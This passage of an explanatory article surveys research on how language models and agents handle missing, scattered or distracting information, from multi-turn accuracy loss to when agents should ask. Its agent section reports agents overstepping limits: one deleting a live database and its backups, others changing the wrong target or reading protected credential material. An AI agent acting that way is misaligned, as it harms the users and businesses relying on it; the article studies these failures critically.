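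Gu and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in the same models, after training that rewarded abstention on incomplete problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking detected 77.8% of the gaps, according to a model that read its chains of thought, and declined to answer 63.6% of the problems. It therefore missed 22.2% of the gaps and, if every refusal followed a detection, noticed another 14.2% but answered anyway. On the same assumption, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning missed 35.3% and noticed another 12.0% but answered anyway. Even after this training, both models failed more often by missing a gap than by answering despite noticing it.

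Gu and colleagues propose training the model to decide whether a problem is answerable before it starts solving it, and to stop if it isn't. They report that models trained this way almost always abstain once they have detected a missing premise. The training can't help when the model overlooks one.

These results suggest that both explanations are right, but for different problems. When a short question lacks an obvious number, models often detect the gap and answer anyway, so rewards and instructions matter most. When the gap is in a long chain of dependencies, models often miss it. Asking for the missing facts doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Kamiński and colleagues tested conversations in which a simulated user supplied those facts on request. They found that perfect knowledge of when to ask would have raised their probe-based system's success rate by at most 8 percentage points.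 Most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the replies.

### When a default is the better reply

A model that stopped at every missing detail would be tiresome. Suppose the tank problem gives the pump's rate but leaves out the 200 litres already in the tank. Strictly, the answer could be anything up to 30 minutes. Most people would assume the tank was empty and answer 30, and a model that asked about its contents would seem pedantic. Every practical question relies on such defaults. This one also assumes that the tank doesn't leak and the pump doesn't stop.

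Training a model to ask clarifying questions can also make it ask when it doesn't need to. In one test in *When and What to Ask*, the original Qwen model answered every clearly specified task directly, while two versions that had been trained to ask questions answered directly only 62.5% and 50% of the time.

Answering without asking for clarification can give better results. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a set of ambiguous questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it reasoned for longer and answered directly than with any of the methods that let it ask first, which the researchers hadn't expected. But ambiguous questions differ from those that lack a number, because a single reply can cover several readings of an ambiguous question.

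The reward used by Tong and colleagues penalises even a stated assumption. For the farmer, though, "Saturday, assuming the soil was about 40 mm short of full on Monday" might be more useful than a question, because it gives a provisional date and shows which figure to check. Answering only "Saturday" would hide the guess. For the dog's medicine, asking for the weight is better than stating a guess, because the owner might give the dose without checking it, and the question takes only one line. Whether to ask depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be. Weighing these matters most when an agent is about to act on the answer.

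## Information that is buried, scattered or mixed with distractions

Even after the user has supplied any missing facts, a model can fail to use a fact in its context. This can happen when the facts arrive over several messages, are far from the question or are mixed with irrelevant material.

### One request over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one at a time in later messages, ending with the melting. A second model plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation.

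Jay gains 20 − 8 = 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs 5 hours. Without the melting, the answer would be 3 hours, so a model that gave that answer before receiving the detail about melting must now correct it.

The researchers compared three ways of giving a model the same information: the original request, the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces over several messages. They used the list to measure the loss from rewording alone. They ran 600 requests across six kinds of task on 15 models, ten times each. On average, the models kept 95% of their original score with the list but only 61% over several messages. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

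Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to reliability, not ability. For each request, they defined

ability = 90th percentile of the ten scores  
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. But four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On these tasks, with the usual percentile formula, a model that gets between two and eight of ten runs right has an ability of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A fall from ten correct runs to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. The result shows that models can often still solve the task over several messages, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

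Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off deliberate randomness, doesn't help much when a request is spread over several messages. At that setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 30 points, compared with 2.8 when it received the complete request at once. A small difference in an early reply can change the later ones.

### Results on newer models

Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses on four of the original tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all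 six tasks and reports losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 of the requests. The table shows the percentage that four of the newest models got right, first when they received the complete request and then when it was spread over several messages.

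| Model | Maths | Code | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

These models lost little or nothing on code. Their losses on database queries and tool calls look large, but some may come from the test itself. Five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database queries right, although their abilities differ widely. On tool calls, the small and much older Llama-3.1-8B scored 56%, more than any model in the table. Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, so they would have marked a model wrong if it had made most of the calls in earlier replies and added only the last one at the end.

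When a question is split across several messages, the rewording can account for more of the lost performance than the conversation does. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 factual questions into pieces and had ten models answer them with a search system that adds relevant documents to the prompt. Performance fell by 11.7% on average. With a standard system that searches by meaning, listing the pieces in one message lowered performance by 7.2 points, and spreading them over several messages reduced that loss by 1.2 points. The pieces made a worse search query than the original question, and searching again after each message found some of what the first search had missed. Without any search, rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4.0 points lost.

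Some models' scores hardly drop. In Handa and Azad's test, Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, although its answers varied more between runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores, lost 5.4 points.

Scores also fall in conversations where each message asks something new. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 for the opening question to 59.0 for the first follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. These drops are weaker evidence about the effect of scattering facts, because the follow-up questions may be harder. In *ToolTurns*, the model that graded the replies also couldn't see tool results from earlier requests, so it may have misjudged answers that relied on them.

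### Does the model build on its own early guess?

Laban and colleagues' main explanation is that models answer too early. They fill the gaps with assumptions, which stay in the context with the user's facts. Once a model has answered "3 hours", it tends to revise that answer instead of starting again. Longer replies contain more assumptions, which may be why reasoning models, whose replies were a third longer on average, did no better.

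Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model interprets the user. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and only supplies the next fact. A model may take that as approval and treat the melting snowballs as an extra detail rather than a correction. The test doesn't let the user say "no, that's wrong", as a real user often would. The two explanations are compatible, since a model might keep its early guess because it misread the message.

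Li and colleagues tested the effect of the guesses directly. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising accuracy from 69% to 75%. The model's replies cause failures, but they also contain useful work. Removing them lowered scores on code by 13 points and raised scores on tool calls by 22. The gain on tool calls may come from removing early guesses, but it may also come from the scoring problem described above, because a model with no earlier calls in its context has to make all of them at the end.

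The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. Among conversations whose task had a right or wrong answer, 48% had at least one such edit that turned the failure into a success. That figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers tried about six edits per conversation and some would have worked by luck. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

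### Facts far from the question

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* reported that models were worse at using a fact near the middle of a long input than one near the beginning or end. Laban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in conversations, where models gave too much weight to the first and last messages.

Part of the difficulty could be that attention spreads thin. Suppose an attention head gives the relevant token a score that is higher by s than the score of each of n irrelevant tokens. Softmax then gives the relevant token this share of the attention:

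share = e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 8, the share is 91% among 300 irrelevant tokens and 9% among 30,000.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether prompt length affects accuracy even when a model can find the facts. They put the facts at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. Separately, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question word for word. With MMLU questions padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still copied 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

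Blank filler also reduced performance. In one example, the prompt stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model correctly gave x3 as 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, its output gave x2 as 100 and then described the value of x2 as unknown.

Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers hid the filler from the attention mechanism, so thinly spread attention can't be the whole explanation. The only remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question. Models encode this distance, and they may handle long distances badly because training included fewer of them.

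The results for larger models are less consistent. With 30,000 blank tokens added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K but none on adding three listed numbers, and Gemini gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers that could be scored. Newer models may do better. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 handled 76 of 100 questions correctly whether the evidence was recent, deep in a long conversation or in a condensed version of the history. The small Qwen3-VL-8B failed 26 questions when the evidence was deep in the conversation but got them right after the software condensed the conversation.

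Long inputs are harder for models to use when they contain similar-looking material. In the eight-needle version of the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists scores at or near a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the gaps show that advertised context length is a poor guide to how well a model can use that context. A farmer's irrigation log poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale because its entries look alike.

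### Irrelevant clauses

A short prompt can also contain distractions. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changing the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of Jay's snowballs are smaller than the rest, which might lead a model to subtract five. They reported performance drops of up to 65%.

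The conclusion about changed names and numbers is shaky. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight. Models that struggle with larger numbers have trouble with arithmetic, not necessarily with understanding the question.

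With only 100 problems, the retest could have missed some real drops in score. But the drop across so many models isn't strong evidence of a real effect, because they all answered the same problems. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model's score would have dropped. The retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It also left out the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't weaken the original findings about them.

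The closest evidence on current models comes from Chen and colleagues, who added a proposal to a complete request and withdrew it in the same message. For example, a shopper who wants four bags suggests two, then decides against it. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points across eight models. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, lost 20 and 18 points. The drops were smaller for Gemini 3.7 Flash (0.7 points), DeepSeek V4 Flash (1.5), Claude Sonnet 5 (2.2) and GPT-5.6 Luna (6.4).

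Most of the current models' losses were on school maths, where the drops ranged from 2 points for Gemini to 11 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A withdrawn proposal is arguably more distracting than a remark about small snowballs, because it gives an alternative value for a number the solution needs. Current models therefore seem far less distractible than the 2024 results suggest, though distractions still lower their scores.

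In four models, four proposals made and then withdrawn during a conversation lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four harmless clarifications. When a withdrawn proposal made a model fail a task it had otherwise solved, its final reply included the rejected content about 60% of the time.

### False statements

Chen and colleagues also tested messages in which the shopper asks for four bags, then changes the order to two, so the model should ignore the first number. Accuracy across the eight models was 5.7 points lower than when the shopper asked only for two. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no drop on average, while Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped 5.4 points. On maths, all four current models in the table dropped between 3 and 7 points.

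If nothing corrects the false statement, the model can detect it only if it conflicts with something else in the problem. Suppose the user types that 6 snowballs melt every 15 minutes instead of 2. Jay would then lose 24 an hour while making 20, so he would never reach 60, and a model that calculates this should flag the figure. If the user types 3, the answer becomes 7.5 hours, which is plausible enough that the error would not show.

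As with missing premises, a model may detect the conflict and still answer as if nothing were wrong. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, reasoning training made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, including some based on false claims.

### Restating the facts

If models do worse because facts are scattered, gathering the facts should help. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the facts. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, and compared this with a plain summary and with a memory system that stores and retrieves facts. The table shows average accuracy on four tasks.

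| Remedy | Model | Several messages | With the remedy | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the facts in a final message | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 93.0% |
| Repeat earlier facts in every message | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 65.3% | 93.0% |
| Summarise the conversation | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 54.7% | 86.9% |
| Store and retrieve facts | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| Rewrite as one request | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
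| Rewrite as one request | GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 72.6% | over 90% |

The first row understates how much restating can help. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the list of facts in a new conversation and 76.6% when the same list came at the end of the old one, so the leftover conversation lowered its score by about 14 points. This supports the advice from Laban's team to gather all the requests and start a new chat.

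The restatement's content also matters. The plain summary barely helped overall and lowered accuracy on database queries from 52.5% to 44.9%. A summary can carry the model's own guesses forward as if they were facts. One rule for Liu and colleagues' rewriter was to take figures only from the user and ignore the model's replies. However, the rewriter had learned its rules from a few examples of how this test splits requests, so it might help less with real users.

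Handa and Azad found that repeating the earlier pieces closed the gap completely for search systems that first extracted names or keywords from the query, but only partly for the others. For long inputs, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant passages and then answer from a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. This raised GPT-4o's already high score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%.

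Training can reduce the problem without a rewriter. Chen and colleagues trained four small and mid-sized models to give the same answers over several messages as they gave to the complete request. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary training on example answers. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with a withdrawn proposal fell from 38% to 23%.

A farmer who has mentioned the soil reading, the rain and a change of field in separate messages doesn't have to wait for such training. They can copy the current figures into one message in a new chat, which takes a minute and leaves out the mistaken "Wednesday" from the old one.

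## What agents do when a task is underspecified

If a chatbot misreads "the field" and answers "Wednesday", the farmer can notice the mistake before any water flows, but an agent that controls the pump may already have opened the valve. Suppose the farmer tells the agent to top up the field, meaning the east one, and it waters the west one and logs that the field is full. The agent later reads that entry, applies it to the east field, and puts off the next irrigation for more than a week while the maize there dries out. Every step after the first was reasonable, given what the log contained.

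In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more damaging case at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a test copy of a system, but its instructions didn't restrict it to that copy. It deleted the live database and the backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. They worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran five combinations of agent software and model on the 2,208 prompts, with nobody confirming the agents' actions. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing, did more than the job required, or both.

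Those percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because 30 of the 32 wordings leave the action or the target at least partly open. A more worrying result is that the agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The mathematics of acting on partial information starts from a hidden state, s, which is the true situation: how dry each field is, say, or which one the farmer means. The agent can't see the state directly. It receives observations, o, such as a sensor reading, and from these it can form a belief, b, which gives every possible state a probability. After an action a and a new observation o, the belief changes in two steps:

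predicted b(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)  
new b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × predicted b(s′) / Σ_s″ Z(o | s″, a) × predicted b(s″)

T is the probability that the action turns state s into state s′, so the first line predicts the state after the action. Z is the probability of that observation in each state, so the second line shifts weight towards states where the observation is more likely. If T and Z are right, the belief retains everything from the history that matters for the next choice.

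Language model agents usually work from a growing log of text. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that two logs can support the same belief but lead to different actions because the model responds to the text, which is a form of prompt sensitivity. They propose keeping the belief outside the model, in a small program that updates it. The model sees only the current probabilities, so two logs that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt.

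They tested this with GPT-4o on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, listening again is better than opening the door that seems safe, which is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two sounds from the same side, the probability that the other door is safe rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%, and opening it is worth about +6.7 points.

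With no record of its belief, GPT-4o opened a door after the first sound in all 40 games and won 32. It did the same when it kept notes on its belief in words. When it was given the program's probabilities, it listened more before choosing and won 38. That advantage may be partly luck, since the same set-up won only 21 of 25 games in a separate run. On a larger task, breaking into a simulated network with 64 possible states, the scores were too uncertain to rank the three methods, though the notes in words had the highest average. The researchers also did less than the abstract describes. They ran two of the six comparison methods and three of the ten planned variations, and skipped the replication on a second model.

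The larger obstacle is that the program needs T, Z and a list of all possible states in advance. An engineer could supply these for a sensor that measures soil moisture, but nobody has a table of what farmers might mean by "the field", with a probability for each phrase they might use.

### Six kinds of gap in AM-Bench

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how different gaps affect the same tasks. Their 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include setting permissions on a shared folder, transcribing audio and scheduling a meeting. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the inputs and tools needed to produce it, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do or read. In one task, the full request is to count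 the lines in a file. With an ambiguous goal, the request is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and with a missing goal, the prompt names the file but includes no request.

Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) each ran in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each model ran every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run was complete if it produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the rules in the full version. It succeeded if it was both complete and compliant.

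| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
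| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when goals were unclear and by 51.3 points when context was unclear. Unclear context also added about 66,600 tokens per run, a 62% increase, much of it probably from searching. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness more closely, on the 27 tasks with usable records. The model consulted a misleading source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with the full request.

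Unclear constraints, by contrast, lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so a user who checked only the finished work would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The test's design explains some of the drop in completion, since an agent can hardly finish a task that the request doesn't mention. The checks on required steps are also strict. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed every content check, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had opened a preview page instead of listing the available tools first.

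No one answered the agents' questions either. A run that stopped to ask what the user wanted usually counted as incomplete, even though asking is often the best response to a missing goal. But in many unfinished runs, the agent never asked a question. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex left 112 of 141 runs unfinished without breaking a rule, and it asked for clarification in only 55 of those 112.

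Success on complete requests poorly predicted success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest across the six incomplete versions. The harness also affected success rates, and its effect varied by model. In NanoBot, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 30.6% of incomplete runs, the highest rate of all 20 model and harness combinations, while GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 4.9%.

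### Marked against rules they never saw

The compliance scores are arguably unfair, since agents can't follow rules that nobody gave them. In the meeting task, for example, the full request bans the agent from opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that the packets expose credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that "appears useful". An agent that then opens the packet has broken the rules, though a conscientious human assistant would probably have opened it too.

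Scoring this way can be defended because a user's limits exist even when the user forgets to write them down. If an agent reads a password it shouldn't have, the password is exposed, even if the mistake was innocent. Holding every version to the same standard also shows the effect of an omission. On that view, the 4.7% measures how much of the users' protection depended on written rules and warnings. Agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the rules were included, so the 4.7% isn't evidence that they ignore rules.

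The versions with ambiguous constraints come closer to testing judgement. In the meeting task, the request still bans "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool description presents the packet as necessary to complete the submission. The description doesn't hint that the packet contains credentials, so a careful agent would have had to ask what was in it. Across all tasks, agents complied in just under half of these runs. A better test would remove the rule without encouraging the agent to do what the rule prohibited.

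### What answers could have recovered

Since no agent got a reply, Huang and colleagues estimated what replies might have achieved. They took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task with the full request. All other runs kept their results. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and F is the success rate with the full request, then

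estimated success = average of (1 − C)J + CF

| Version | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

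When a constraint was missing, answering agents' questions would barely have helped, because agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. Those runs would have succeeded 64.8% of the time with full information, which amounts to only 3.2% of all runs. If every agent had asked, success would return to 76.5% by the same method. Agents have little reason to suspect that a prohibition is missing, because the request looks complete without it, whereas a missing goal is obvious.

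The estimate assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then performs as if it had known it from the start. It therefore counts rules the agent broke before asking as if they had been followed. This may inflate the estimated gain in compliance for missing constraints, which is 4.7 points, nearly as large as the share of runs in which the agent asked a question. A gain that large is possible only if the agent also broke a rule in at least nine in ten of those runs, and the user's answer could not have prevented the violation if it happened before the question.

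Leaving agents' questions unanswered also favours harnesses whose agents guess instead of asking. NullClaw's agents asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with about 10% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's success rate was slightly below Codex's (19.9% against 22.2%), but its estimated success rate with questions answered was well above Codex's (36.0% against 29.6%).

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks and compared agents with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A second model played the user and answered them. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three tries on tasks from one of the paper's three sources.

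| Model | One piece missing | With questions | Two pieces missing | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

Pu and colleagues chose only tasks that all three models had solved with the complete request. They also made sure that half of the incomplete versions were ones that agents always failed without the missing information. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about everyday requests. The recovery is more informative. Asking helped every model, and all three then scored higher with two pieces missing than with one, perhaps because a bigger gap is easier to notice.

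Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can do more harm than leaving the detail out, because it encourages a confident guess. In AM-Bench, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. The agents' unanswered questions may explain part of that difference. For goals, which agents asked about most, estimated success with answers is higher when the information is missing than when it is ambiguous.

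Agents often fail underspecified tasks even when they can ask for clarification. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the best system completed 48.6% of 516 tasks that were underspecified, impossible or in need of the user's approval.

### Acting before looking

An agent could often find the missing information by checking. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already contains three other things. The request doesn't mention them, and an agent that orders the whole cart without checking buys them too. The example comes from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 failed runs by an agent using GPT-5-mini. Thirty were from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and 30 were from AppWorld, a set of tasks across everyday apps.

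| What went wrong | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without gathering a fact it needed | 8 | 11 |
| The fact was in its context, but the agent didn't use it | 20 | 10 |
| Something else | 2 | 9 |

When asked to delete a payment card from every app, for instance, the agent deleted it from one and assumed no other app had it. The samples are small, so the shares are rough estimates. Eight failures out of 30 are compatible with a true share from about 14% to 44%.

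The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned the AppWorld labels. For ALFWorld, a script counted a fact as unused whenever the agent had seen enough of the right objects but failed to pick up, clean, heat, cool or deliver them as required. That rule would also apply to an agent that knew what to do but got stuck in a loop, so the 20 may be too high.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose a second agent that steps in before any action that changes something, such as sending money or deleting a file. It searches the record for relevant facts, looks up missing ones without changing anything, and approves or rejects the action. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Having GPT-5-mini criticise its own proposed actions, without looking anything up, slightly lowered its score.

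Most of GPT-5-mini's gain on the harder tasks came from a simpler part of the full method, the instructions telling the main agent to explore first and to inspect contents instead of guessing them. Those instructions alone raised the score to 60.4%. On the easier tasks, the second agent contributed more, raising completion from 72.0% to 78.0%.

An agent can't learn what only the user knows by exploring its environment. In AppWorld, the second agent is instructed to approve an action if it still can't determine whether the action is correct, so a payment can go through even when the agent is unsure about it. Exploring can also be harmful. Many of the violations in AM-Bench consisted of reading protected material, and an agent that explores more before acting would presumably read more of it.

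### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, but only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. If the agent reports a single confidence score, a low score could mean either. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent write two numbers at every step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for its doubt about the request. The doubt score runs from 0 (every detail specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent has to ask for clarification if it reaches 0.5.

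Matsnev tested this with five models on a simulated shop and on ALFWorld, with 100 tasks in each setting. Half of the tasks lacked a detail, such as a shirt's colour or the place to put a mug. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks (precision) with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

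Separating the two doubts raised F1 by about 0.28 on average compared with using a single confidence figure, but F1 still averaged only 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household chores. An agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Accuracy, which also counts the times an agent rightly didn't ask, averaged 49% for shopping and 68% for chores. The method distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones fairly well for chores but no better than chance for shopping. Shopping may be harder because almost any request leaves some details open, and the agent can't tell which details the shopper cares about.

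Task success fell slightly, from 28.6% when agents reported a single confidence figure to 27.0% when they reported two separate ones. Matsnev suggests that assessing the request uses up reasoning the agent needs for the task, though a difference this small could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident in every setting under all three methods Matsnev compared.

### Deciding whether to ask

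Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. They argue that an agent should ask when the value of the information outweighs these drawbacks.

Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance that "the field" means the east field and a 30% chance that it means the west. Watering the right field scores 1, watering the wrong one scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the agent acts on the more likely reading, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it asks and gets a clear answer, it waters the right field and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask.

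| Chance that the likelier reading is right | Loss from a mistake | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 98% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 98% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

At 98%, acting is better, unless a mistake costs 10 instead of 1. In general, if p is the chance that the likelier reading is right, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of asking, acting is better when

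p − (1 − p)L > 1 − c, or p > 1 − c / (1 + L)

If a correct action earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and asking the user first loses 0.1, an agent should act without asking only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a mistake loses 10 points, that threshold rises to 99.1%. A fixed threshold such as Matsnev's 0.5 therefore can't suit both watering a field and deleting a database, because mistakes in the two tasks do different amounts of harm.

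The drawbacks of guessing and asking also depend on the circumstances. If the farmer won't see the message until Monday and the crop is already dry, waiting may do more harm than watering the wrong field. Frequent questions may also become less useful. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, presumably some without reading them closely. If the agent can settle the matter by checking last week's log, that is usually better than guessing or asking.

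The calculation is reliable only if the probability is accurate. An agent that puts the chance at 98% but is right 80% of the time expects 0.96 from acting but gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, less than it would have got by asking. Unstated rules are harder still, because the agent may assign no probability to their existence. If the farmer has promised a neighbour not to pump from the shared canal at weekends but hasn't written that down, an agent that is certain about the field will start the pump on Saturday.

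## How a simulator is used to check advice

A domain simulator is a program that computes the outcome of an action from a model of the subject, such as crop growth or the flow of power through a grid. Software can use one to test advice before a chatbot recommends a day or an agent starts a pump. The few lines of arithmetic that gave Saturday for the east field were a very small simulator of the field. A simulator's results depend on its inputs and not on the wording of the prompt, so it can catch some errors caused by rewording if the inputs are right.

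### The checking loop

Suppose a language model advises the farmer to give the east field 70 mm of water on Sunday. A simulator can't run that sentence, so the language model or another program first translates it into a field, a date and an amount. The simulator uses these, along with its soil and weather data, to simulate the week day by day. The software then adds a few of the results to the language model's context, and the model revises its advice. This repeats until the advice stops changing or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

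With the farmer's water balance as the simulator, two rounds might look like this.

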